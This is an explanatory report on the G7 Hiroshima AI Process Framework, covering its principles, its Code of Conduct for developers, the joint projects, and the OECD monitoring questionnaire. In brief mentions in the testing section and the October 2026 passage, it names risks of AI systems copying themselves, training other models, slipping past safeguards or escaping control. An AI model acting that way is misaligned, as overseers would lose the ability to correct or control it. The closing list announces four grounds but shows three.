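# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework of December 2023

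## How did the Framework come about, and what was agreed in December 2023?

The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework ("the Framework") is a voluntary package of texts on advanced artificial intelligence. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks that the G7 leaders began at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The G7's digital and technology ministers agreed the Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. The package consists of an OECD report, two sets of guiding principles, a code of conduct for organizations that develop the most advanced systems, and a list of joint projects.

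### The bodies and the terms

The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The presidency rotates each year, and the holder hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. Japan held it in 2023 and Italy in 2024. The European Union participates fully but is not one of the seven members. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), lists the EU among the "member countries and regions" at the 1 December meeting.

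The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) worked with the G7 throughout. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation, mostly of developed economies, that does policy research and writes standards for governments to follow. Its 2019 AI Principles give general guidance on trustworthy AI. GPAI, which Canada and France founded, is more practical. It began work in June 2020 with research and pilot projects on responsible AI. It has since joined with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name, according to the OECD's *Generative AI* page.

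The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) defines generative AI as systems that create new content, such as text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a prompt. It defines a foundation model as one that developers train on large amounts of data and can then adapt to many different tasks. The G7 texts use the term "advanced AI systems" and give foundation models and generative AI as the main cases. They set no technical threshold, so nobody can tell from the wording alone exactly which models the term covers.

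Governments agree on the wording of a voluntary international instrument and then urge others to follow it. No parliament ratifies it, and no court or regulator can punish an organization for ignoring it. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it. The OECD (2024) cites the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which negotiators finalised in March 2024, as an instrument that would do so. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes in *AI for Good* that the G7's code leaves room for flexibility and innovation but depends heavily on the willingness of companies and governments to adopt it. G7 members can still write similar duties into their own laws, a choice the ministers expressly left open.

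### From Takasaki to the September statement

The G7 was discussing AI some years before ChatGPT. When its digital ministers met at Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, they recalled that they had begun discussing AI principles in 2016 and that this had contributed to the OECD's 2019 text. The *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) from Takasaki is mostly about other subjects, such as data flows, telecoms networks and internet governance, but in its passage on AI the ministers recognised a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term". They planned further talks on governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, with the OECD analysing policy and GPAI running practical projects.

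Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the leaders adopted that list of topics almost unchanged. They told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted that the head of OpenAI had told US lawmakers that same week that regulating AI was essential. The G7 leaders asked only for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year".

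On 31 May the OECD held an online roundtable of experts, which it summarised in its *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023). It also sent the G7 members a questionnaire, and in July and August it drafted a report from their answers.

The ministers took up this report at an online meeting on 7 September. The meeting lasted an hour, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's official summary, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), so the working group had presumably settled the text beforehand. The package took shape at this meeting more than at Hiroshima. In their statement, the ministers (G7, 2023) endorsed the OECD report, work towards guiding principles for all AI actors, a code of conduct for developers, and cooperation on projects, which became the four parts of the Framework. They described the code as one of the most urgent priorities for global society, listed ten possible principles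 for developers, and set a deadline of the end of the year for a comprehensive framework.

### What the OECD asked, and what the members answered

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the results of that questionnaire and briefly describes how generative AI had developed over time and across countries. The OECD called it a snapshot, indicative of trends in the first half of 2023. Because the respondents were a handful of governments giving their own policy priorities, the report is good evidence of what worried G7 officials that summer but weak evidence of how likely or serious any of the harms were.

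Disinformation and misinformation worried them most, followed by risks to copyright, then privacy, then the worsening of bias and discrimination, according to testimony Canada's privacy commissioner gave to Canadian parliamentarians that autumn (openparliament.ca). The commissioner repeated the first and third places in another statement on 25 October (openparliament.ca, 2023). A privacy regulator has some reason to emphasise privacy's high ranking, but the order is consistent with the ministers' own unranked list of concerns. The commissioner mentioned productivity as a benefit, and the ministers added innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

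A later, wider OECD survey gives some idea of how much such rankings depend on who answers. For its 2024 review of the AI Principles, the OECD asked adhering governments to pick the top five opportunities and top five risks of generative AI from a list. Seventeen answered on opportunities and, by the OECD's count, only seven on risks. Productivity again ranked first among the opportunities, closely followed by healthcare and innovation. Cybersecurity threats now joined disinformation as the top risks, and most respondents also chose bias and safety. The OECD did not single out copyright as a leading risk, although it had apparently ranked second in the G7's answers.

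The December 2023 texts included most, but not all, of what the G7 members had named that summer.

| Priority in the September statement | Where it reappears in December |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | Principle 7 (identifying AI-generated content), principle 12 (digital literacy), joint projects |
| Intellectual property | Principle 11 |
| Privacy and personal data | Principles 5 and 11 |
| Transparency | Principle 3 |
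| Security and safety | Principles 1, 2 and 6 |
| Fairness | No principle of its own |
| Healthcare and climate | Principle 9 |
| Productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship | No principle of its own |

The gap on fairness is odd, since bias came fourth in the commissioner's account of the ranking but the word appears in none of the twelve principles. The absence of productivity is easier to understand, since companies would pursue it without a G7 principle.

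### October: the principles and the code

Between September and the end of October, the ten draft principles became eleven. The European Commission surveyed interested parties on the eleven drafts, as the European Office of Cyprus reported in *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The final text covers the treatment of training data, personal data and intellectual property, which was missing from the September list. In September the ministers had said only that they would keep considering copyright and data protection. The Process also held a high-level meeting with outside groups in October, at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto.

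On 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, the leaders published the two resulting documents, which they welcomed in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The first sets out 11 guiding principles for organizations developing advanced AI systems (the "developer principles"). The second, the International Code of Conduct ("the Code"), expands those principles into 11 actions. The leaders called on developers to commit to applying the Code.

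By 30 October, the G7 had the parts addressed to developers and an OECD report from September, but not the Framework. In their statement that day, the leaders told ministers to speed up work on the Framework, include project-based cooperation, and finish by the end of the year. They also asked for a work plan. Some accounts mistakenly date the whole package to 30 October.

### December: four parts, two of them new

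The ministers finished the job by videoconference on the evening of 1 December, Japan time. Suzuki Junji, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the discussion of AI, and a second item on cross-border data flows shared the two and a quarter hours. In the statement that came out of the meeting, the G7 (2023) ministers set out the Framework in four parts:

1. The OECD's report of September 2023, as a common account of risks and opportunities.
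2. The guiding principles, in two versions: the developer principles of October, and a new version for all AI actors (the "all-actor principles").
3. The Code of October.
4. Project-based cooperation, chiefly research and testing on how to identify AI-generated content.

The ministers identified the all-actor principles and the project-based cooperation as the new elements, but little of the text was new. The all-actor principles repeat the 11 developer principles, extend them "when and as relevant and appropriate" to everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced AI, and add a twelfth on responsible use. The ministers had already announced plans for the projects in September and had welcomed the largest, a Global Challenge on trust in the age of generative AI, before its launch. The December agreement mainly extended the package from developers to the businesses and people who use their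 systems, and formally stated that its parts belonged together.

The ministers called both the principles and the Code living documents and said they would review them as the technology changed. They also repeated, nearly word for word, a reservation made at Takasaki seven months earlier that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". This reservation let the EU, which was then close to adopting a binding AI Act, sign the same text as governments that preferred voluntary rules.

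Five days later the leaders met online, joined by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023) is several thousand words long and mostly covers Ukraine, the Middle East, China, development finance, climate and trade. Two paragraphs near the end, under the heading "Digital", cover AI. In them, the leaders endorsed the outcomes of the ministers' meeting, naming the Framework and the work plan, and repeated the reservation about varying approaches. They also welcomed the British summit and looked ahead to the AI meetings that South Korea and France were to host.

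On 6 December the G7 leaders also called on AI actors to "support" the guiding principles and the Code. In October they had asked developers to "commit to the application" of the Code, and the ministers had kept that phrase on 1 December. The leaders' new wording was weaker but applied to more people. They were probably condensing the text for a long communiqué rather than changing policy, because the work plan they endorsed in the same paragraph still included the request for commitment.

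### The work plan for Italy's presidency

The December work plan listed fairly specific tasks for 2024, when Italy would lead the G7. The G7 would seek support for the principles and the Code from governments outside the group. It would also press AI actors to follow the principles and developers to commit to the Code. It would continue the joint projects, mainly on disinformation and transparency, with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A dedicated website would carry policy news from the relevant countries and list the organizations that had committed to the Code.

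The item that mattered most for the Code's later history was the ministers' undertaking to "develop proposal to introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help developers stay accountable. In cautious wording, they promised only a proposal and did not say who would do the monitoring or what would happen to a company that fell short. Italy took the item up. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that the G7 asked the OECD that year to identify suitable mechanisms. The OECD's reporting system followed in February 2025.

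### Was it the first?

The G7 ministers and leaders both described the Framework as a first. The ministers called it the first successful international framework on the effects of advanced AI to combine guiding principles with a code of conduct. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has since made nearly the same claim on its *Hiroshima AI Process* site. On another official page, the Government of Japan makes a broader claim, writing of "the world's first international framework" without the qualification about principles and a code.

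The broad version of the claim is wrong if it means international rules for AI in general. The OECD AI Principles came four years earlier, and more governments backed them than the seven countries and the EU that made the Framework. The G7 ministers described both the guiding principles and the Code as building on those OECD principles. However, the Japanese page opens by discussing advanced systems such as generative AI, so a generous reader could take the claim to cover only those systems.

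The narrow version of the claim is much easier to defend. The OECD's 2019 text offers values and recommendations to governments, but it has no code of conduct for the companies that build the most capable models. When the OECD asked adherents about their experience with the AI Principles, the main difficulty they reported was turning high-level values into practical measures, and some suggested checking whether the principles suited frontier and foundation models. A list of actions addressed to developers was a real addition. But the claim is true partly because it is so narrow, and being first with this particular combination is not evidence that developers would act on it.

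Matsuo Yutaka, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, said on a Government of Japan web page that reaching agreement within seven months was of great significance, given how fast the technology was moving. Seven months is quick for eight parties with different legal traditions. It helped that the OECD principles already existed and that the agreement needed no ratification. According to the same page, the drafters also kept the wording somewhat abstract so that people with different views could agree to it.

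## What does the Framework ask for, and of whom?

Most of the Framework's requests are addressed to organizations that develop advanced AI systems, whether companies, universities, charities or public bodies. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* details these requests in 11 actions over eight pages. The shorter all-actor principles cover businesses and people who only supply or use such systems. The Code uses "must" only once, in requiring states to respect their existing human rights obligations. For developers, it usually uses "should" and "are encouraged to". The G7 presents the Code as something of a stopgap for developers to follow while governments work out more lasting rules.

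### Testing before release

Under Action 1, the longest of the actions, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both their own tests and independent external ones. The G7 gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to make the system do something harmful or forbidden, so that the developer can fix the weakness before anyone else finds it. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points, especially before the system goes on the market. Developers should also keep records for tracing the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system.

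The G7 lists seven risks to which testing should attend "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the ways a system could make them easier for non-state groups to develop
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or could interfere with critical infrastructure
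- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to society, individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

The Code notes that cyber capabilities can also serve defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system", so a model does not fail the test just because it is good at finding software flaws. The one-sentence principles of December 2023 do not mention bias, but the Code covers it here and again under actions 3, 8 and 11.

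The G7 sets no level of danger at which a developer should hold a system back. Tests and fixes should aim for systems that "do not pose unreasonable risks", and the developer decides which risks are unreasonable. The nearest thing to a prohibition comes before the numbered actions, where the G7 calls it "not acceptable" for organizations to build or release advanced AI in ways that "undermine democratic values", do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, promote criminal misuse, or create substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Read literally, this is broad, since a developer's own tests might well reveal a substantial risk to safety. But the G7 gave no body the job of deciding when a developer has done any of these things.

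The developer principles, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, contain the same sentence, but with "enable criminal misuse" where the Code has "promote criminal misuse". The Code is narrower on this point, because a model can enable fraud without its developer promoting any. The difference may be an accident of drafting, as the leaders published both texts on the same day.

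### After release

Developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse once a system is in use, and act on what they find (action 2). The G7 suggests using bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who report flaws responsibly, and encourages developers to document reported incidents.

Action 3 is the most specific about what a developer should publish. Every significant new release should come with a transparency report. The G7's examples of its contents are:

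- details of evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks
- what the system can do, and the limits that affect where people should use it
- an assessment of its effects on society, such as bias and threats to privacy
- the results of red-teaming that tested whether it was fit to leave development

The report should be clear enough for businesses and users to interpret the system's output. The G7 does not define a "significant" release, so a company that updates its models often and in small steps has some discretion over which releases count as significant.

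Under action 4, developers should share safety information with each other and with governments, civil society and academia. This includes evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. The action also covers incident reporting, but the G7 does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports. A developer could wait six months after a serious failure, tell a few other companies, and still argue that it had worked "towards responsible information sharing".

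### Governance, security and the broader aims

Action 5 asks developers to write, publish and update their policies for managing risk. These include privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs. It also asks them to train staff in their duties under the policies.

Action 6 is about security, and much of it concerns model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and often remove its safeguards. The G7 asks developers to store the weights in a secure environment with limited access, look for insider threats, and review their defences regularly. It says the purpose is to reduce unauthorized access and "unsanctioned release", so a developer that chooses to publish its weights does not seem to breach action 6, although the risk assessment in action 1 would still apply.

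Actions 8 to 10 are easier to satisfy, because most large developers already do something that counts. Action 8 asks for research and investment to reduce risks, and its suggested priorities include child protection, privacy and avoiding bias. Action 9 asks developers to prioritise systems that address the climate crisis, global health and education, and to support digital literacy. Action 10 asks them to help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. The G7 does not specify how much developers should spend on any of this. Action 9 is unusual because it is meant to influence which products companies build, but a company that earned nearly all its money from other products could presumably satisfy it with one good health project.

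### How the wording changed

In September 2023 the G7 ministers listed ten possible principles, each only a line long. By the end of October the drafters had added an eleventh, on data and intellectual property, and rewritten several of the others.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | "prior to deployment" | "across the AI lifecycle" | Wider |
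| Flaws after release | "Endeavor to identify and mitigate" | "Identify and mitigate", with incidents and misuse added | Stronger |
| Security controls | "Invest in" | "Invest in and implement" | Stronger |
| Watermarking and similar tools | "Develop and deploy" | "Develop and deploy", but only "where technically feasible" | Weaker, though the tools should now be "reliable" |
| Technical standards | "alignment with" them | "where appropriate, adoption of" them | Weaker |

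The drafters mostly made the text stricter about what developers should do with their own systems, but less strict where a technique might not work or a suitable standard might not exist.

In December, the G7 ministers extended the developer principles to all AI actors. They recognised that some parts could apply only to developers, but did not say which. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system could hardly publish red-teaming results for a model it did not build, but it could watch for errors and report them.

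Under the twelfth principle, on responsible use, AI actors should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others. This includes learning how advanced AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. The ministers also encouraged AI actors to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

Under the Framework, users of open-source advanced AI also "are not exempt from the intended application of the relevant principles". Without this sentence, a business that downloaded a free model and ran it on its own machines might have assumed that only the original developer had any responsibilities. The Code already covered organizations that develop and publish open models.

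The Code expands the developer principles but is less demanding on training data. The developer principles say that appropriate transparency of training datasets "should also be supported". The Code says only that suitable steps "could include transparency", training methods that protect privacy, or testing and fine-tuning to stop systems from divulging confidential data. A developer could choose fine-tuning, disclose nothing about its datasets, and remain within the wording of action 11. The Code goes further on copyright, encouraging safeguards to respect intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content", a phrase that the developer principles lack.

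### What the qualifiers do

Phrases such as "as appropriate", "commensurate to the risks" and "where technically feasible" appear throughout the Code, and the word "appropriate" alone occurs more than thirty times. This flexibility is reasonable because the Code covers both a university laboratory with one research model and a company with hundreds of millions of users. A fixed list of tests would be either too demanding for the laboratory or too lenient for the company.

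The drawback is that each developer judges for itself what is appropriate. "Commensurate to the risks" is also somewhat circular, because a developer decides how much testing to do from its own view of the risks but may need the testing to check that view.

Some of the requests are fairly firm despite the qualifiers. For example, a developer that published nothing about a major new model would not have followed action 3.

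Governments may also implement the actions in their own way. In September the G7 ministers listed the options as legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or some combination. The same action can therefore be a legal duty in one G7 member and a request in another. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a summary of their training data. A legal duty does not guarantee good disclosure, however. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page reports vague and incomplete summaries, and a preliminary analysis identified 46 models with no summary.

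### An example: action 7 and an image generator

If a company is about to release a system that makes realistic pictures, Action 7 asks it to help people recognise them as AI-generated. The two main techniques are provenance data and watermarks. Provenance data is a record, usually attached to the file, of where a picture came from and what made it. A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself, normally too faint to see, that software can detect. Provenance data can carry more information but is easy to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark tends to survive copying better, though heavy editing can damage it.

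Where it is appropriate and technically feasible, the G7 asks the company to do the following:

1. Put a reliable authentication or provenance mechanism on the pictures its system creates.
2. Include in any provenance data an identifier of the service or model. The data need not identify the user.
3. Try to provide a tool, or an interface for other software, with which people can check whether a picture came from this system.
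4. Collaborate and invest in research on better methods.

The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

These tasks are fairly clear, but the company still has to settle most of the difficult questions. The G7 does not say how much cropping or compression a watermark should survive, or how often the checking tool may be wrong. Nor does it say whether the tool should be open to everyone, which would help journalists but would also let forgers test their edits against it. If the company publishes its model weights, users may be able to switch the watermark off, and the Code does not cover that case. Social media platforms can also delete provenance data when someone uploads a picture. The company cannot prevent this, and action 7 is addressed to developers rather than platforms.

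Even if the company did everything well, its tool would recognise only pictures from its own generator. Someone who checked a suspicious image and got a negative result would learn that this generator probably did not make it, but not whether it was a real photograph. Common standards would help, and in action 10 the G7 encourages developers to work on them. According to the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, three international standards bodies, IEC, ISO and ITU, announced a collaboration in 2024 on the authenticity of AI and multimedia content, which has since produced a paper mapping the existing standards. The collaboration is not one of the G7's joint projects.

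### The joint projects and what came of them

The Framework's fourth part, project-based cooperation, contains no requests to companies. The G7 ministers expected this cooperation to help evaluate provenance mechanisms that let users identify where content originated and labels that show when AI generated it. They then listed several initiatives, some of which had begun before the Hiroshima summit and had little to do with provenance or labelling.

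The Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI was the closest fit. It was to be an open competition in which teams would submit and test ideas for countering disinformation. The organisers included the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank, the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, the German engineering association VDE and AI Commons. The OECD's *Call for Partners* promised "tangible evidence about what works and what doesn't". The idea predates the G7 talks, as the OECD's *Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI* traces it to a ministerial meeting in December 2022.

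The competition was slow to start. In September 2023 the ministers expected a launch that year, but AI Commons' *Trust in the age of Generative AI* gives 2024 as the year of the announcement. The agenda in the OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention* lists a twenty-minute slot for the Challenge at the end of a one-day conference in Paris in November 2024. The convention became an annual event, and its participants agreed on a shared direction in a Montreal Memorandum in 2025. AI Commons has since recast the competition as a "Global Trust Challenge", which *What would an AI system have to demonstrate to be trusted?* describes as developing criteria for trustworthy AI in six sectors, including healthcare and journalism. AI Commons is still looking for institutional partners. Neither it nor the OECD names a winning team or reports any test results on these pages, so the promised evidence on disinformation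 has apparently not arrived.

Japan proposed the GPAI Tokyo centre at a GPAI ministerial council in December 2023, to support research in line with the principles and the Code, and it opened on 1 July 2024 inside a national research institute, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). Its first main task was SAFE, a project on the safety and assurance of generative AI. The plan was to map existing work on AI safety, assess it, and present solutions to governments. About 400 experts received the call for participation and 18 took part, according to the centre's *SAFE Project*. They first met in October 2024 and finished at the end of that year.

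SAFE produced two reports and a searchable database of risks and possible remedies. One report covers technical trustworthiness and data governance. The other maps safety risks and solutions, with an emphasis on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of task. Three months was a short time for so broad a subject, and the clearest product came from mapping, the first of the three steps. The reports also lack governments' formal backing. According to a notice in GPAI's *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025), GPAI and OECD members did not have to approve the text, and readers should not take it as their position.

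The centre has since moved on to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 its head, Harayama Yuko, presented case studies from interviews with companies and other organizations in several countries, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). This work is useful, but it is quite different from the evaluation of provenance and labelling that the ministers had in mind, which none of the listed projects appears to have published.

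The two remaining items were existing partnerships that the ministers added to the list. The United States and the European Union had signed their arrangement on AI research on 27 January 2023, almost four months before the Hiroshima summit. It covered weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Fourteen months later, the two sides reported that their working groups had made progress by "defining critical milestones for deliverables" (White House, 2024, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*). This was progress in planning, and the statement included no finished results.

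In March 2025, the Polish Institute of International Affairs noted that the council that oversaw the arrangement had last met in April 2024, and thought its meetings would most likely end, for reasons given in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025). By August 2026, EU-US relations were so poor that Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech*, described even areas of shared interest, such as access to electronic evidence, as "currently non-starters". Scientists may have quietly continued working under the arrangement, but probably little joint work has survived.

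The partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on AI for development has produced the most, although it is an aid programme and relates mainly to principle 9. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) announced an £80 million collaboration, to begin in Africa, with £38 million from Britain. It built on AI4D, a Canadian and Swedish programme that dates from 2020, according to AI4D's own timeline.

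By April 2025 there were 12 AI research laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, along with three regional policy hubs, according to *AI for Development* (2025), an annual programme review by the British foreign ministry (FCDO). Researchers with grants from the programme had also contributed to the AI strategies of six countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, and of the African Union. The ministry, which largely funds the programme, gave the first year an A+ but acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. The innovations had reached 1,100 people, all through projects from the earlier phase, and no further innovations were ready to expand.

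The United States no longer takes part, and the British review describes the involvement of USAID, the US aid agency, as "previous". According to Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the funders now coordinating the work are IDRC itself, the British and German governments, and the Gates Foundation.

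## Who has signed up, and how is the Code monitored?

Governments join the Friends Group, whose members declare support for the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies, charities and international bodies can join the Partners' Community, which helps with the Friends Group's activities. They can also publish reports through the OECD on how they apply the Code. These reports are the only monitoring the G7 has set up.

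### The Friends Group

Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group of 49 countries and regions in May 2024, alongside an OECD ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports him as saying that members would work to implement the guiding principles and the Code. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, officially defines the group more loosely, as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Neither account mentions a duty to pass laws, report progress or make companies follow the Code, so joining seems to commit a government to very little.

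This probably helps explain why the group has grown steadily. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later in 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025.

| Date | Friends Group (countries and regions) | Partners' Community (organizations) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet founded |
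| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (Friends Group), October 2026 (partners) | 70 | 52 |

The latest figures come from the ministry's lists, as reported by 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The 70 are 69 countries and the EU.

The number of countries somewhat overstates the group's reach. In October 2025, 27 of the 57 member countries belonged to the EU, whose AI Act already bound them to much stricter rules. The group also included India, the United Arab Emirates and eight countries in Southeast Asia, but only three in Africa. China and Brazil were not members, although Brazil sent an observer to the group's next meeting.

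That meeting, the second in person, took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* that 34 of the 66 members took part, nine of them at ministerial level. The participants agreed on an action plan for the coming year, in which members and partners volunteered to run workshops, share information or train people.

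In the plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) names only Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore as project leaders. Some of their projects are useful for spreading the Code. Singapore and Japan, for example, are comparing it with the AI guide of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, which should help companies there see where one set of practices satisfies both. Thailand planned a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan to try out a policy toolkit for governments. But most members have not signed up for any project, and roughly half did not attend the meeting.

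### The Partners' Community

Japan launched the Partners' Community in February 2025, at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting. The partners include AI developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, Japanese telecoms and electronics companies, the World Bank, and non-profits such as SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Partnership on AI, another non-profit, joined in October 2026.

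Partners supply much of the action plan's content. SaferAI offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most capable systems, and the World Bank is setting up an AI academy with Japan for Friends Group members. Korea's Fayston Preparatory School offered to compare the OECD's questions with school accreditation rules. Some other entries describe existing work, such as Anthropic's transparency website and safety policy, and the AI information cards that the software company Autodesk had already published. It is hard to tell how much of this work would have happened without the plan.

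Companies can be partners without publishing a report. Adobe and Palo Alto Networks, for instance, are partners but had published no report through the OECD by 30 November 2026.

### From the Trento mandate to version 2.0

In the December 2023 work plan, the G7 had promised only a proposal for monitoring. Under Italy's presidency, this became a task for the OECD. In an annex to their Trento declaration of 15 March 2024, the G7 ministers asked for "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct". The quotation comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit that is itself a partner. The request covered only organizations that committed to the Code voluntarily.

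The OECD chose a questionnaire. Between 19 July and 6 September 2024, 20 organizations in ten countries tested a draft. The ministers discussed the results at Cernobbio in October, and the G7 settled the final version in December. The OECD opened the system on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
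2. managing risks and securing information
3. reporting publicly on systems
4. governing the organization and handling incidents
5. authenticating content and tracing its origin
6. research and investment
7. advancing human and global interests

Together the themes cover the Code's 11 actions. Organizations answered mostly in their own words, and at very different lengths. An appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2025 reports, including one of 10 pages from the Japanese company ABEJA, one of 18 from Hitachi and one of 23 from Amazon. A reader who wanted to know how many companies used a particular test had to read and interpret every answer.

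Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, was more interested in getting businesses to use AI. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders launched a plan for AI adoption and said they would use the results of the Hiroshima AI Process "to foster trust". In December, the ministers met in Montréal, where they noted the interest in continued use of the reporting system and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

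The OECD was ready with a pilot of a revised questionnaire by the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, and organizations from seven countries helped to refine it. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before France hosted the G7's digital ministers. The OECD (2026) made three changes that matter most to a reader of the reports:

- The questionnaire distinguishes between organizations that develop models, those that build applications on them, and those that deploy AI, so each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role.
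- Several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers. The boxes make it possible to count how many organizations report a practice, and the text explains how they carry it out.
- New questions ask about AI agents.

The OECD also shortened and simplified the form to attract small and medium-sized companies. In its launch announcement, it said it wanted to move "beyond large model developers". This is sensible if the aim is to spread good practice, since far more organizations deploy AI than train large models. However, a rising number of reports may not mean that more developers of the most advanced systems, for whom the Code is intended, are following it. A report from a small company that uses someone else's model is weak evidence of that.

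In their 29 May declaration, the ministers commended the revision and welcomed the expansion of the Friends Group to more developing countries, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They also agreed that experts would continue discussing how to detect AI-generated content.

The ministers met online again on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of the most capable models. In a statement, the French chair addressed malicious use and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and called for a more coordinated G7 approach to sharing information on risks and incidents. 春夏冬 reports that the chair listed the OECD reporting system, the work of standards bodies and an international network on measuring advanced AI among the existing efforts the G7 could draw on. The ministers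 considered a dedicated high-level group as one option but did not decide to create it.

France has therefore given the reporting system two different purposes. In May it was a simpler form for smaller businesses, and by October it was also a possible source of information on the most dangerous models. Both may be feasible, but the second requires candid answers from perhaps a dozen large developers, and more reports from small businesses do not help with that.

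### What the OECD does with a report

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules. In outline, a report goes through these steps:

1. An organization in an eligible jurisdiction answers every question and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. OECD staff check that the organization is eligible, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials open.
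3. The OECD publishes the whole report under the organization's name.
4. If the organization has also committed to the Code, the OECD lists it under the "HAIP Brand", a public display of participants' names and logos.
5. The organization reports again within 12 months.

An organization is eligible if it is based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of the OECD's conditions. The jurisdiction need not be an OECD member, since the Indian company Infosys has reported in both years. Under version 2.0, an organization need not develop its own models.

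The OECD does not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. For example, a developer might write that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and link to a general page about safety on its website. If the page opens, the report passes, even if the developer did not run those tests on its latest model. The OECD may ask for further information that it will not publish, but it still does not judge the substance. It also warns readers that inclusion under the HAIP Brand does not mean that it endorses a developer or certifies compliance with the Code.

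An organization may lose its place under the brand on any of four grounds:

- It turns out not to be in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed a report for more than a year.
- It misses a deadline for supplying additional material that the OECD has requested.
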